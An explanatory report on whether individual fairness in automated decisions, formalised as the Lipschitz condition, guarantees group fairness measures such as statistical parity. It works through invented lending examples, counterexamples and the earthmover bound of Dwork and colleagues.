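# Does Individual Fairness Guarantee Group Fairness?

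## What individual fairness and group fairness require

Individual fairness and group fairness are two standards for judging decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Individual fairness requires treating people alike when they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions, such as the acceptance rate or the error rate, to be equal across sexes, races or other groups. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) traces the idea that like cases deserve like treatment back to Aristotle. Most of the mathematical definitions of fairness now in use come from machine learning research, because a lender or employer that automates its decisions has to state its standard exactly.

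A bank might score loan applicants on their income, debts and payment history, with no access to their sex, and always give the same answer to two applicants with the same score. It could still approve two thirds of the men who apply and only one third of the women. If the bank treats each applicant fairly, can this result still be unfair to women? In this report, *the implication* is the claim that any decision rule that satisfies individual fairness must also satisfy group fairness.

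The question matters legally to American lenders. Under a doctrine known as disparate impact, regulators could use statistical gaps between groups to identify discriminatory lending, even when the lender did not intend to discriminate. In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule that removes the doctrine from its regulation on equal credit opportunity. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the rule takes effect on July 21. If individual fairness guaranteed group fairness, the change might do borrowers little harm, since treating comparable applicants fairly would close the gaps by itself.

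A decision rule is a function M that takes a person's features x and returns that person's chance M(x) of a favorable outcome, such as getting a loan. A rule with a fixed cutoff gives everyone a chance of either 0 or 1, while a rule that includes a lottery can give someone a chance in between, such as 0.6.

### Four measures of group fairness

Suppose twelve men and twelve women apply to the bank. The software gives each applicant a score, its estimate of the chance that they would repay, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.75. This invented table also lists whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real bank can observe.

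| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.75 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Approve |
| Men | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| Women | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Approve |
| Women | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 6 | Refuse |

*Statistical parity*, which many authors call demographic parity, requires equal rates of favorable decisions. Write G for the applicant's group, m for men, w for women, and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. The condition is then

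P(Ŷ = 1 | G = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = w),

where the left side is the share of men whom the bank approves. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%, against 4 out of 12, or 33%, for women, so the bank fails.

Statistical parity takes no account of who would repay. In the table 7 of the 12 men would do so and 5 of the 12 women. These shares, 58% and 42%, are the groups' *base rates*. A bank with perfect foresight, lending to exactly the people who would repay, would approve 58% of men and 42% of women and would fail the test too. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this a serious flaw and proposed a measure that perfect foresight always satisfies. *Equalized odds* compares men with women separately among those who would repay (Y = 1) and among those who would default (Y = 0):

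P(Ŷ = 1 | G = m, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = w, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

With y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates. The bank approves 6 of the 7 men who would repay (86%) and 3 of the 5 such women (60%). With y = 0, it compares false positive rates. The bank approves 2 of the 5 men who would not repay (40%) and 1 of the 7 such women (14%). Both pairs of rates differ, so the bank fails again. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker requirement that only the true positive rates match. The rationale is that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The bank fails this requirement too, because its true positive rates differ.

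*Calibration* concerns the scores and leaves the approvals aside. Among people with the same score, the same share must turn out positive in each group, and that share must match the score. With R for the score,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = m) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = w) = r.

At a score of 0.75, 6 of 8 men and 3 of 4 women would repay, which is 75% in both cases. At 0.25, 1 of 4 men and 2 of 8 women would repay, which is 25% in both cases. The scores are therefore calibrated, and a loan officer has no reason to trust a given score more for one group than the other. The same 24 decisions are fair by calibration but unfair by the other three measures, so a claim that individual fairness delivers "group fairness" has no definite meaning without a specified measure.

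### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the maxim about treating similar people similarly into an inequality. A rule M is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

On the right, d is the *similarity metric*. It measures how different two people are for the purposes of this decision, usually on a scale from 0, for people who are interchangeable, to 1, for people who are as different as the task allows. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. On the left, M(x) and M(y) are the chances of each outcome that the rule gives the two people, and D measures how far apart those chances are. One common choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible outcomes.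 With only two outcomes, approval and refusal, this is the difference between the two chances of approval. If x has a chance of 0.9 and y a chance of 0.6, D is 0.3, and the rule is fair to this pair if d(x, y) is at least 0.3. The name comes from mathematics, where a function is called Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes.

If the distance between two of the bank's applicants is the difference between their scores, the cutoff breaks the condition. Applicants with scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.5 apart, but their chances of a loan are 1 and 0, a difference of 1. Cutoffs often fail this way because people just above and just below the line are nearly alike but get opposite answers. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equals her score would satisfy the condition, since these two applicants' chances would differ by only 0.5.

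The condition limits how differently two people may be treated but never requires any difference. As Dwork and colleagues note, a bank that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would satisfy it under any metric, because the difference in treatment would always be zero. Two people at distance 1, by contrast, may receive any treatment. The choice of d alone determines what the condition forbids, so it is a policy choice.

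### Other measures that count as individual

Several other measures are called individual fairness. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that these measures share a core requirement that any failure should leave finite evidence of unfairness. The Lipschitz condition fits this description well, because two applicants and their chances of a loan are enough to prove a violation. A gap in approval rates among a handful of applicants, however, could be due to chance in who applied.

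The simplest alternative is the *flip test*, which changes only an applicant's protected attribute (the trait that defines the groups, such as sex or race) and checks whether the decision changes. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat this as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. The test amounts to setting the distance to zero between people who differ only in the protected attribute. Any rule that ignores the attribute passes automatically, however heavily it relies on proxies. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, illustrate this weakness with a synthetic hiring model that uses hair length and work experience, which both correlate with gender. Flipping the gender entry reveals nothing because gender is not an input to the model. Their method instead pairs each woman in the data with a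 similar man, minimizing the total distance between partners, and then looks for women whose outcome differs from their partner's.

*Counterfactual fairness* changes the attribute together with everything it causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's prediction have the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where that person had belonged to another group. In symbols,

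P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where A is the protected attribute, a its actual value and a′ any other value, X the person's other recorded features, and A←a′ the instruction to set the attribute to a′ and recompute whatever depends on it. The recomputation needs a causal model, which the analyst has to assume.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone passes the flip test, since race is not an input. It fails counterfactual fairness, because the same driver, had he been of another race, might have bought a blue car and paid less. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model the insurer can repair this by using both color and race, which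 lets the formula subtract the part of the color preference that comes from race and recover aggressiveness. The repaired formula fails the flip test, because changing the race entry while the car stays red changes the price. Each formula therefore passes one "individual" fairness measure and fails the other.

*Equality of benefit* compares what people get with what they deserve. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, assign each person i the benefit

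bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1,

where ŷᵢ is the decision and yᵢ the true outcome. Someone who gets a loan she will not repay has a benefit of 2, someone who gets the right decision has 1, and someone the bank wrongly refuses has 0. Among the 24 applicants there are three people with 2, three with 0 and eighteen with 1. Perfect fairness means the same benefit for everyone, and an inequality index of the kind economists apply to incomes can then express how far a rule falls short. This measure needs no similarity metric, but it takes the recorded outcomes as the truth about what each person deserves.

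Used without qualification, "individual fairness" means the Lipschitz condition.

### Why equal rates do not protect individuals

Dwork and colleagues proposed their condition because they thought a rule could satisfy statistical parity and still flagrantly mistreat individuals. They gave three examples, each with a rule that keeps parity between a protected group S and everyone else.

*Fairness Through Awareness* calls one failure of statistical parity *reduced utility*. Suppose that families in S steer their most talented children toward science and engineering and the less talented toward finance, while families outside S do the reverse. An organization that wants talent but knows nothing of the culture of S recruits people with a background in economics. It can hire from S and from the rest at equal rates and still pass over the most talented members of S in favor of less talented ones.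 The organization makes this mistake without meaning harm, because it ignores membership in S and so can't see that an engineer from S and a financier from outside are alike in talent. A similarity metric can take group membership into account, unlike a rule that is blind to it.

In the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of S so that their poor results will later justify excluding the group. Dwork and colleagues admit that this behavior is senseless and use it to show how much parity permits. Their milder variants are more believable. A firm might choose members of S at random and accidentally build up a bad record for the group. Or it might interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an auditor without taking care to invite the best ones. Their source for this last practice is a private communication, so it is better treated as plausible than as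 documented. Hardt and colleagues describe how the same result can arise without ill will. If a lender has little data on one group, its software may select qualified applicants from the well-documented group and choose almost at random from the other, while accepting the same percentage of each.

*Subset targeting* exploits the fact that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser shows an advertisement to members of S who are likely to want the product and to an equal share of outsiders who are very unlikely to want it. Exposure is equal, but most of those who respond are members of S. It is hard to say who is harmed in this case, but the harm is clear in a later example from the same paper. Suppose the law protects people with HIV as a group, and a company wants to avoid those who have developed AIDS. The company puts everyone with AIDS into one category,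 adds enough HIV-negative people to keep the proportions equal, and refuses to serve anyone in that category. Parity for HIV-positive people holds exactly, yet the company excludes every person with AIDS and loses only a little other business.

Speicher and colleagues describe two classifiers, one of which accepts half of each of three groups. One of these groups has four people, only one of whom deserves acceptance. The classifier rejects that person and accepts two of the other three.

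These examples concern statistical parity, but a rule can also satisfy the other group measures while treating similar individuals differently. Suppose a bank approves only applicants whose surnames begin with a letter from A to M. If surnames are spread evenly across men and women, and across those who would and would not repay, then approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are the same for both sexes. Yet Ms. Adams gets a loan and Ms. Young, with identical finances, does not. The bank could also satisfy calibration by giving every man the male base rate of 7/12 as his score and every woman the female base rate of 5/12. A man and a woman with identical finances would then have different scores. Equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. For any rule with equal rates, one can construct a causal story that fits the data and makes the rule counterfactually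 unfair, as Silva (2024) pointed out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, a reply to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022).

So a rule can satisfy group fairness and still violate individual fairness. This does not show whether individual fairness guarantees group fairness.

### Implication, compatibility and correlation

People who ask how individual and group fairness are related may be asking whether one implies the other, whether a single rule can satisfy both, or whether they tend to increase and decrease together. The answers to these questions are largely logically independent, but writers often treat evidence about one question as if it settled another.

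Individual and group fairness are trivially compatible, because a bank that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan satisfies the Lipschitz condition, statistical parity and equalized odds all at once. But that bank learns nothing from its data and lends to people who will default. A rule that a bank would want to use cannot satisfy some combinations of individual and group criteria. The best-known result of this type concerns only group measures. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration within each group and two balance conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The balance conditions require that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who turn out negative. The bank's scores are calibrated and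 neither exception applies, so at least one balance condition must fail. The first does, since applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.68 if they are men and 0.55 if they are women.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe individual and group fairness as often mathematically incompatible. If a model's outputs differ between groups and a bank adjusts them afterwards to reach parity, the adjustment has to depend on the group, so similar people in different groups get different results. Binns argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. He imagines an employer who corrects a hiring model that favors men, and a rejected man who complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. He attributes the conflict to unstated assumptions about the purpose of the selection and the source of the disparity. Both positions can be right, because the mathematical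 conflict arises once the data and the similarity metric are fixed, and Binns questions whether there was good reason to fix them that way.

Correlation is a matter of degree, and it concerns rules that satisfy neither standard perfectly. The example of the 24 applicants shows that it can be positive or negative. If the bank replaces its cutoff with a lottery in which each person's chance equals her score, the violation of the Lipschitz condition disappears, and the gap in approval rates shrinks from 33 percentage points to 17, with 58% of men and 42% of women getting loans on average. Both kinds of fairness improve. If the bank then raises every woman's chance by 17 points, the approval rates become equal, but a woman who scored 0.75 has a chance of 0.92 while a man with the same score has a chance of 0.75, even though the distance between them under the metric is zero. Group fairness improves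 again, but individual fairness gets worse. Only data can show which pattern is more common among real decision rules.

The claim that individual fairness implies group fairness covers every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so one exception refutes it, and no number of favorable cases or positive correlations can establish it. The plain lottery appears to be an exception, because it satisfies the condition for every pair of applicants and still leaves a gap of 17 points. Dwork and colleagues proved that such gaps cannot exceed the distance between the two groups on the metric, so the implication approximately holds for groups that are close together. Someone who believes it holds more widely has to find fault with the example, most obviously with the scores, which put most of the women far from most of the men.

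## The argument that fair treatment of individuals removes group disparities

The lottery treats every pair of applicants fairly but still leaves a gap of 17 points. This is surprising because the argument that individual fairness guarantees group fairness looks simple. A group's approval rate is an average of the bank's decisions about its members. If the bank treats each woman exactly as it would treat a man with the same finances, then no woman loses anything by being a woman, and it is hard to see what could cause a gap between the two groups' rates.

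The idea is also attractive in practice because many lenders do not know their applicants' race or religion and so cannot calculate a rate for each group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that individual fairness suits such settings because its definition does not mention groups. If individual fairness guaranteed group fairness, a lender could be sure of equal rates between groups it cannot identify.

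The argument has five steps:

1. The rule treats people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects.
2. Group membership is not a relevant respect.
3. So membership by itself changes nobody's treatment.
4. If membership changes nobody's treatment, the group averages are equal.
5. So there is no disparity between the groups.

Step 1 is one part of individual fairness. The Lipschitz condition also limits how differently a rule may treat people who are somewhat alike, but the argument needs only the case where d(x, y) = 0. Under step 2, two people who differ only in membership are at distance 0, so the condition allows no difference between their chances, which is step 3. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, so the argument depends on step 4.

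*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) gives a loan example that appears to support step 4. Six people apply for a loan. Three have a protected attribute that should not affect the decision, and three do not. In each group of three, two have another attribute that is essential for getting the loan. A bank that considers only the essential attribute approves two of the three applicants in each group. Any other rule that treats applicants alike when they match on that attribute also gives the two groups equal approval rates. Mendez and Kampik call individual and group fairness complementary, which is true in this example.

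Now suppose that a second member of the protected group also lacks the essential attribute, and the bank keeps its rule. It approves two of the three people outside the protected group and one of the three inside it. The bank still treats people with the same essential attribute alike and ignores the protected attribute.

### Where the argument breaks down

A group's approval rate depends on how the rule treats each kind of applicant and on how common each kind is in the group. If x stands for a profile of relevant features and g for a group,

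P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = Σₓ M(x) · P(X = x | G = g).

The sum is over all profiles. Step 3 makes M(x) the same for men and women, so M doesn't depend on g. But P(X = x | G = g), the share of group g with profile x, can differ between men and women, because steps 1 to 3 don't require these shares to be equal.

At the bank, a person's profile is their score. Two thirds of the men and one third of the women score 0.75, and the rest score 0.25. The table shows the formula's results for four rules that ignore sex.

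| Rule | Chance at 0.75 | Chance at 0.25 | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Lottery by score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| Same chance for all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Approve only low scores | 0 | 1 | 33% | 67% |

With only two profiles, the gap is the product of two differences:

gap = [M(0.75) − M(0.25)] × [P(0.75 | men) − P(0.75 | women)].

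The second bracket is always one third here, so the gap disappears only if the bank treats high and low scorers identically. With more than two profiles, differences can also cancel out, for example if men are more common at both extremes and women in the middle. The rates are then equal only by coincidence, and a small change in the rule could make them unequal.

Step 4 seems plausible because "membership changes nobody's treatment" has two meanings. It can mean that membership makes no difference among people with the same profile (conditional independence, Ŷ ⊥ G | X), or that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict whether they get a loan (overall independence, Ŷ ⊥ G). Steps 1 and 2 establish conditional independence, but the conclusion requires overall independence. The words "by itself" limit step 3 to the first meaning, and step 4 omits them.

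A more general formula covers rules that do take membership into account. Let M(x, g) be the chance for someone with profile x in group g. The gap between men and women is then

Σₓ [M(x, m) − M(x, w)] · P(x | w) + Σₓ M(x, m) · [P(x | m) − P(x | w)].

The sum on the left is the part of the gap due to unequal treatment, and the sum on the right is the part due to the different makeup of the groups. Individual fairness removes only the part due to treatment. In the adjusted lottery, where the bank raised every woman's chance by 17 points, treatment contributes −17 points and makeup +17, so the rates are equal. If the bank withdraws the increase to treat people with equal scores equally, the 17-point gap returns.

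Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that enforcing consistency between individuals can reproduce disparities between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* suggests that enforcing individual fairness alone could even worsen them, because the same constraint may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others. In the example above, individual fairness increased the disparity from 0 to 17 points for the bank that had reached parity by adjustment.

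The error rates used in equalized odds are averages of the same kind. Creditworthy men have higher scores on average than creditworthy women, so the lottery gives the men a better chance of a loan. Step 4 therefore still fails when the comparison is limited to creditworthy people.

The conclusion holds trivially in one special case. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if applicants' features vary continuously and the decision is yes or no, only a rule that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Any change from no to yes would separate two people who are almost identical. Approval rates are then equal in all groups, but the bank is no longer choosing among applicants. If the bank may use lotteries, it can give some applicants a better chance than others, and approval rates can again differ between groups.

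### What does follow

Steps 1 to 3 do establish a more limited kind of equality. For every profile x,

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, G = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, G = w).

This is *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal rates of favorable decisions among people with the same relevant features. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists it among the group measures and describes the relevant features as those considered "legitimate". The bank's cutoff satisfies it because all men and women who score 0.75 are approved and none who score 0.25 are, even though the overall approval rates of the two sexes differ by 33 percentage points.

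The result holds only if the comparison uses all the features that the rule uses. Suppose that a bank considers income and payment history, and an auditor compares men and women with equal incomes. If payment histories differ between the sexes at the same income, the auditor may find a gap in approval rates even though the bank treats people with the same income and payment history alike. She would have to judge whether payment history is a legitimate factor, because the answer doesn't follow from the formula.

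Conditional parity is also weaker than individual fairness. A bank could choose by surname among people with the same score and still approve equal shares of men and women at each score. Conditional parity also doesn't limit how differently the bank treats people whose scores are close but unequal, such as those just above and just below the cutoff.

### Whether every disparity has an individual victim

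If individual fairness guaranteed group fairness, every group disparity would involve a breach of individual fairness, meaning that the bank treated someone worse than a similar person. People who see a large gap often assume that such a breach occurred.

Ben-David and colleagues describe what such a victim would have to show. They imagine that a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar institution. Her success suggests that the university made a mistake, but it does not yet show unfairness, which they regard as a matter of comparison. Her case becomes stronger if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

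They require that individual unfairness be provable from a set of at most k people, where k is 2 for the Lipschitz condition. The proof must still hold if the other applicants change or the rule treats them differently. For example, if Ms. Adams got a loan and Ms. Young, who had the same finances, did not, their two cases prove unfairness no matter who else applies.

A gap in approval rates has no such lasting proof. Even the full list of applicants doesn't provide one, because later applicants can close the gap. The bank's cutoff approves 8 of 12 men and 4 of 12 women. If another twelve women apply with scores of 0.75, the bank approves them all, and the women's rate rises to 16 of 24, the same as the men's. The disparity is gone, although the original 24 people and their decisions are unchanged.

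This difference alone does not refute the contrapositive, because every disparity could still come with an unfairly treated pair. The lottery is a counterexample because it produces a gap between the sexes without treating anyone worse than their equals.

The cutoff refuses two women and one man who would have repaid. A defender of the contrapositive might reply that these women are obvious victims, but each has the same score as the men the bank refused. The bank made an error in each woman's case, and Ben-David and colleagues note that for equalized odds or equal opportunity, a single wrong decision is the only "proof" an individual could offer. Even if errors count as unfairness, the claim still fails for statistical parity, because a bank with perfect foresight would approve a larger share of the men than of the women.

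Ben-David and colleagues still want to connect individual harm to groups, partly because ordinary group measures give a member of a disadvantaged group no way to argue that her own treatment was unfair. Their method identifies the mistreated people in each proof, then gives every person a score. The score can be 1 for anyone mistreated in some comparison and 0 for everyone else, or it can be the probability that a randomly drawn set of other people would prove the person's mistreatment. Averaging the scores within each group shows whether one group bears more of the harm.

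Suppose the bank refuses two of the four women who scored 0.75 and approves everyone else with that score, ten applicants in all. By the 0-or-1 measure, 2 of the 12 women (17%) and none of the men are mistreated. The probability version gives each refused woman a value of 10/24, because ten of the 24 applicants would show that she was mistreated, and the women's average is about 0.07.

The calculation works only if the fairness notion specifies who is worse off. The Lipschitz condition does not, because it treats any excessive difference as a violation, whichever person it disadvantages. If the bank's auditor counted everyone in an unfair pair, she would count the eight men who scored 0.75 as well as the four women, and would report that the problem affects 67% of men and 33% of women. Ben-David and colleagues prove this point in general using two people, one from each group, who form the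 only unfair pair. If the fairness notion does not specify which of them is worse off, the two groups' unfairness scores are identical by symmetry, whichever person suffered.

### Gaps that come from qualification or policy

Bian and You also deny that a gap is enough to show mistreatment, but they argue from everyday cases. They distinguish discrimination from differences in results that come from choices or unprotected attributes. For example, assistant professors earn less than full professors, and people in banking and in security earn different salaries. Bian and You think that calling these differences discrimination confuses the two concepts.

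Their policy example comes from Denmark, where a foreigner's eligibility for a work permit depends on salary. Bian and You argue that if foreign workers earn more than Danish citizens because of this requirement, this does not mean that foreigners are the privileged group. The averaging formula shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose, with invented figures, that one job pays everyone 30,000 kroner a month and another pays everyone 60,000, and that Danes are evenly divided between the two. If permits require a salary of at least 50,000, every foreign worker has the better-paid job. Foreigners then earn 60,000 on average and Danes 45,000, although every employer pays equal wages for equal work.

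The state, however, does not treat the two groups alike, since a Dane may take the job that pays 30,000 and a foreigner may not. The employers in the example satisfy individual fairness, but the permit rule satisfies it only if citizenship is a relevant difference.

Bian and You caution against treating every explained gap as harmless, because education and wealth are often proxies for gender, race or ethnicity. If a university promotes men more readily than equally good women, paying everyone of the same rank the same salary satisfies step 1 for pay, but unfair promotion still lowers women's average salary.

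The examples weaken the claim that fair treatment of individuals removes group disparities, because they describe gaps that arise without any unequal treatment in the decision at hand. This is consistent with Bian's statement elsewhere, in the workshop slides *Do Existing FAIRNESS Measures Suffice?* (2025), that individual and group fairness are "not inherently incompatible". The slides support the statement with correlations between measures, but two kinds of fairness can be compatible and correlated without one guaranteeing the other.

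### Three ways to repair the argument

Step 4 becomes true if we add the premise that the groups are alike, so that every profile is equally common among men and women. The part of the gap due to makeup is then zero. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) similarly says that individual and group fairness can hold together if the groups have similar distributions of features. However, the equal rates come mostly from the added premise, because any rule that looks only at the profile then produces them, including a cutoff that violates the Lipschitz condition. The full condition matters when the groups are close but not identical, because it stops small differences between people from turning into large differences in treatment. The premise is also false in many disputed cases, where the groups differ in their base rates.

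Another option is to keep the premises and draw a weaker conclusion. "There is no disparity among people with the same relevant features" follows without any assumption about the groups, but its value depends on which features count as relevant. For the car insurer that prices by color, it means that owners of red cars pay the same price whatever their race. This does not address the complaint that one race pays more because its members like red. Another weaker conclusion concerns the group scores of Ben-David and colleagues. If no applicant is mistreated relative to another, the average mistreatment is zero in both groups, so individual fairness guarantees equality on this measure. But this follows from how the measure is defined, and it does not reduce the gap in approval rates.

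The most ambitious fix changes which differences between people count as relevant. Suppose that four of the eight women who scored 0.25 did so only because past employers underpaid them, and the bank corrects their scores to 0.75. Eight men and eight women then have high scores, and any rule that uses only the corrected scores approves both sexes at the same rate. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes this approach, using a causal model to describe an imagined, morally preferable world in which the protected attribute has no unfair effects. It argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in that world. Binns likewise attributes the apparent conflict to the blunt application of fairness measures.

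Counterfactual fairness can yield the same result. It requires each woman's chance of a loan to be the same as it would have been had she been a man, with all the consequences for her income and career. Women's overall approval rate therefore equals the rate they would have had as men. If sex shares no common cause with the other features, and men and women do not select themselves into applying in different ways, that rate is the actual rate for men, and statistical parity follows. Step 4 holds on this reading because step 3 is much more demanding, since the decision must now be free of the effects of membership on a person's whole history and not only avoid using membership itself.

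After the repair, a man and a woman with the same recorded score of 0.25 may now have different chances of approval. To justify treating them as unequal, the bank must already have a view about which differences between men and women are unjust. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair About Individual Fairness?*, raises this as a general problem. Individual fairness was supposed to explain what fairness is, but applying it requires prior knowledge of what is fair. Fleisher accepts that it is still useful for bringing such judgments together, but denies that it can replace group fairness. A bank that corrects the scores until the two groups match will get equal approval rates, but only because it has already built the judgment that the groups ought to match into the similarity metric.

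## When treating similar people similarly limits the gap between groups

Real groups seldom have exactly the same mix of profiles, but they may come close. Dwork and colleagues showed how large a gap can still arise between such groups when a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

### The earthmover theorem

Call the groups S and T, and let S(x) and T(x) be the share of each group with profile x. The acceptance rate of S is then rate(S) = Σₓ M(x) · S(x), and likewise for T. Dwork and colleagues define the *bias* between the groups as the largest gap that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce:

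bias(S, T) = max [rate(S) − rate(T)], over all M with |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y.

Bias in this sense depends only on the two groups and the metric, though a particular rule may produce a much smaller gap. The bias is the same in either direction, because swapping acceptances and refusals turns a permitted rule that favors S into a permitted rule that favors T by the same amount.

The *earthmover distance*, also known as the Wasserstein distance, takes its name from a picture in which each group is a pile of earth spread over the profiles. It is the least work that can reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A plan h(x, y) gives the share of the earth that goes from profile x in S to profile y in T. For each x, the amounts leaving must add up to S(x), and for each y, the amounts arriving must add up to T(y). The distance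 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y), summed over all x and y.

The theorem requires d to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two people never exceeds the length of a detour through a third. Then

bias(S, T) ≤ EM(S, T),

and if no two people are more than 1 apart, the two sides are equal.

A pairing argument proves the inequality. Suppose each group has 100 members, and match every member of S with one member of T. Within each pair, the Lipschitz condition keeps the difference between the two chances at or below the distance between the two people. Now average over the 100 pairs. Since everyone appears in exactly one pair, the average difference in chances is the gap between the acceptance rates. The gap therefore cannot exceed the average distance within the pairs. This holds for every way of matching the groups,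 including the one with the smallest average distance, which is the earthmover distance. If the groups differ in size, the plan h matches fractions of people, and the same argument reads

rate(S) − rate(T) = Σ h(x, y) · [M(x) − M(y)] ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

Every pair in this proof has one member from each group, so a rule that treats similar people alike only within each group does not guarantee a limit on the gap between groups.

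Some permitted rule reaches this limit. The worst rule assigns a number to each profile so that the average in S exceeds the average in T by as much as possible, while no two numbers differ by more than the distance between their profiles. Finding it is a linear program, and the dual is finding the transport plan with the smallest average distance. By a standard result, both problems have the same optimal value. That result allows any numbers, but chances must lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest number from all of them makes the lowest value 0 and leaves the gap unchanged. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the highest value is then at most 1, so the numbers are valid chances and a bank could use the rule.

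When some distances are greater than 1, the earthmover distance can overstate the largest gap. Replacing every distance above 1 with 1 fixes this, because the theorem is exact for the shortened distances. The change does not affect which rules are permitted, since two chances can never differ by more than 1.

The result also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a choice among several loan products. Dwork and colleagues sort the outcomes into those that members of S receive more often and the rest, which reduces the problem to two outcomes without breaking the Lipschitz condition. The protection also holds for later decisions that use only the outcome. In one of their examples, an advertising network assigns visitors to one of 66 market segments, and a credit card company uses the segment to choose which card to show them. If the network assigns segments by a lottery that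 satisfies the condition, and the company knows only the segment, then the company's offers satisfy the condition too.

### An example with three scores

Suppose each applicant has a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. The shares below are invented.

| Score | Share of group S | Share of group T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
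| 1 | 10% | 50% |

In a sample of 100 people from each group, we can pair twenty members of S who score 0 with the twenty members of T who have the same score. Thirty more pairs match at 0.5 and ten at 1. This leaves forty members of S with a score of 0 and forty members of T with a score of 1. These last forty pairs are at distance 1 and the others at distance 0, so the average distance is 0.4. No permitted rule can therefore produce a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

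The next table shows four rules that satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

| Chance of acceptance | Rate in S | Rate in T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the score | 25% | 65% | 40 points |
| Half the score | 12.5% | 32.5% | 20 points |
| 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 minus the score | 75% | 35% | 40 points, in favor of S |

The rule "chance equals score" produces a gap of 40 points, which is the limit. This also proves that no other pairing has a smaller average distance. A pairing with an average distance of 0.3, for instance, would cap the gap at 30 points, but this rule produces 40. The gap halves if each step in the score adds half as much to an applicant's chance, and it disappears if every applicant has the same chance.

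If a regulator measured distance as three times the difference in scores, the earthmover distance would be 1.2, or 120 points. That would be useless as a limit because no gap can exceed 100 points. If every distance above 1 were reduced to 1, the theorem would again give 0.4.

The same reasoning applies to the 24 bank applicants. Moving a third of the women from a score of 0.25 to 0.75 makes their scores match the men's, and one third times 0.5 is about 0.17. The lottery in which each applicant's chance equals their score has a gap of 17 points, which is therefore the largest gap any individually fair rule can produce for these applicants.

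### The worst rule and the likely rule

The theorem describes only the worst permitted rule. When the distance between the groups is large, individual fairness does not guarantee similar acceptance rates, but a bank may still achieve them. A bank that gives everyone the same chance of acceptance satisfies both individual and group fairness at any distance, so *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* overstates the conflict when it says the two cannot hold together if the groups' features are very different.

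A lender may nevertheless prefer the rule with the largest gap between groups. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the company making the decisions chooses the permitted rule that best serves its own aims. Suppose the three scores are true chances of repayment, the groups are equally large, and the bank gains one unit from each loan repaid and loses one from each default. Out of 100 applicants, 30 have a score of 1, 30 have a score of 0.5 and 40 have a score of 0. If each applicant's chance of getting a loan equals their score, the bank expects to gain 30 units, because it lends to everyone who is sure to repay and nobody who is sure to default, and it breaks even on the rest. No rule could earn more. Halving everyone's chance of a loan halves the gain to 15 units, and deciding every application by coin toss loses 5. So the most profitable individually fair rule also has the largest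 gap.

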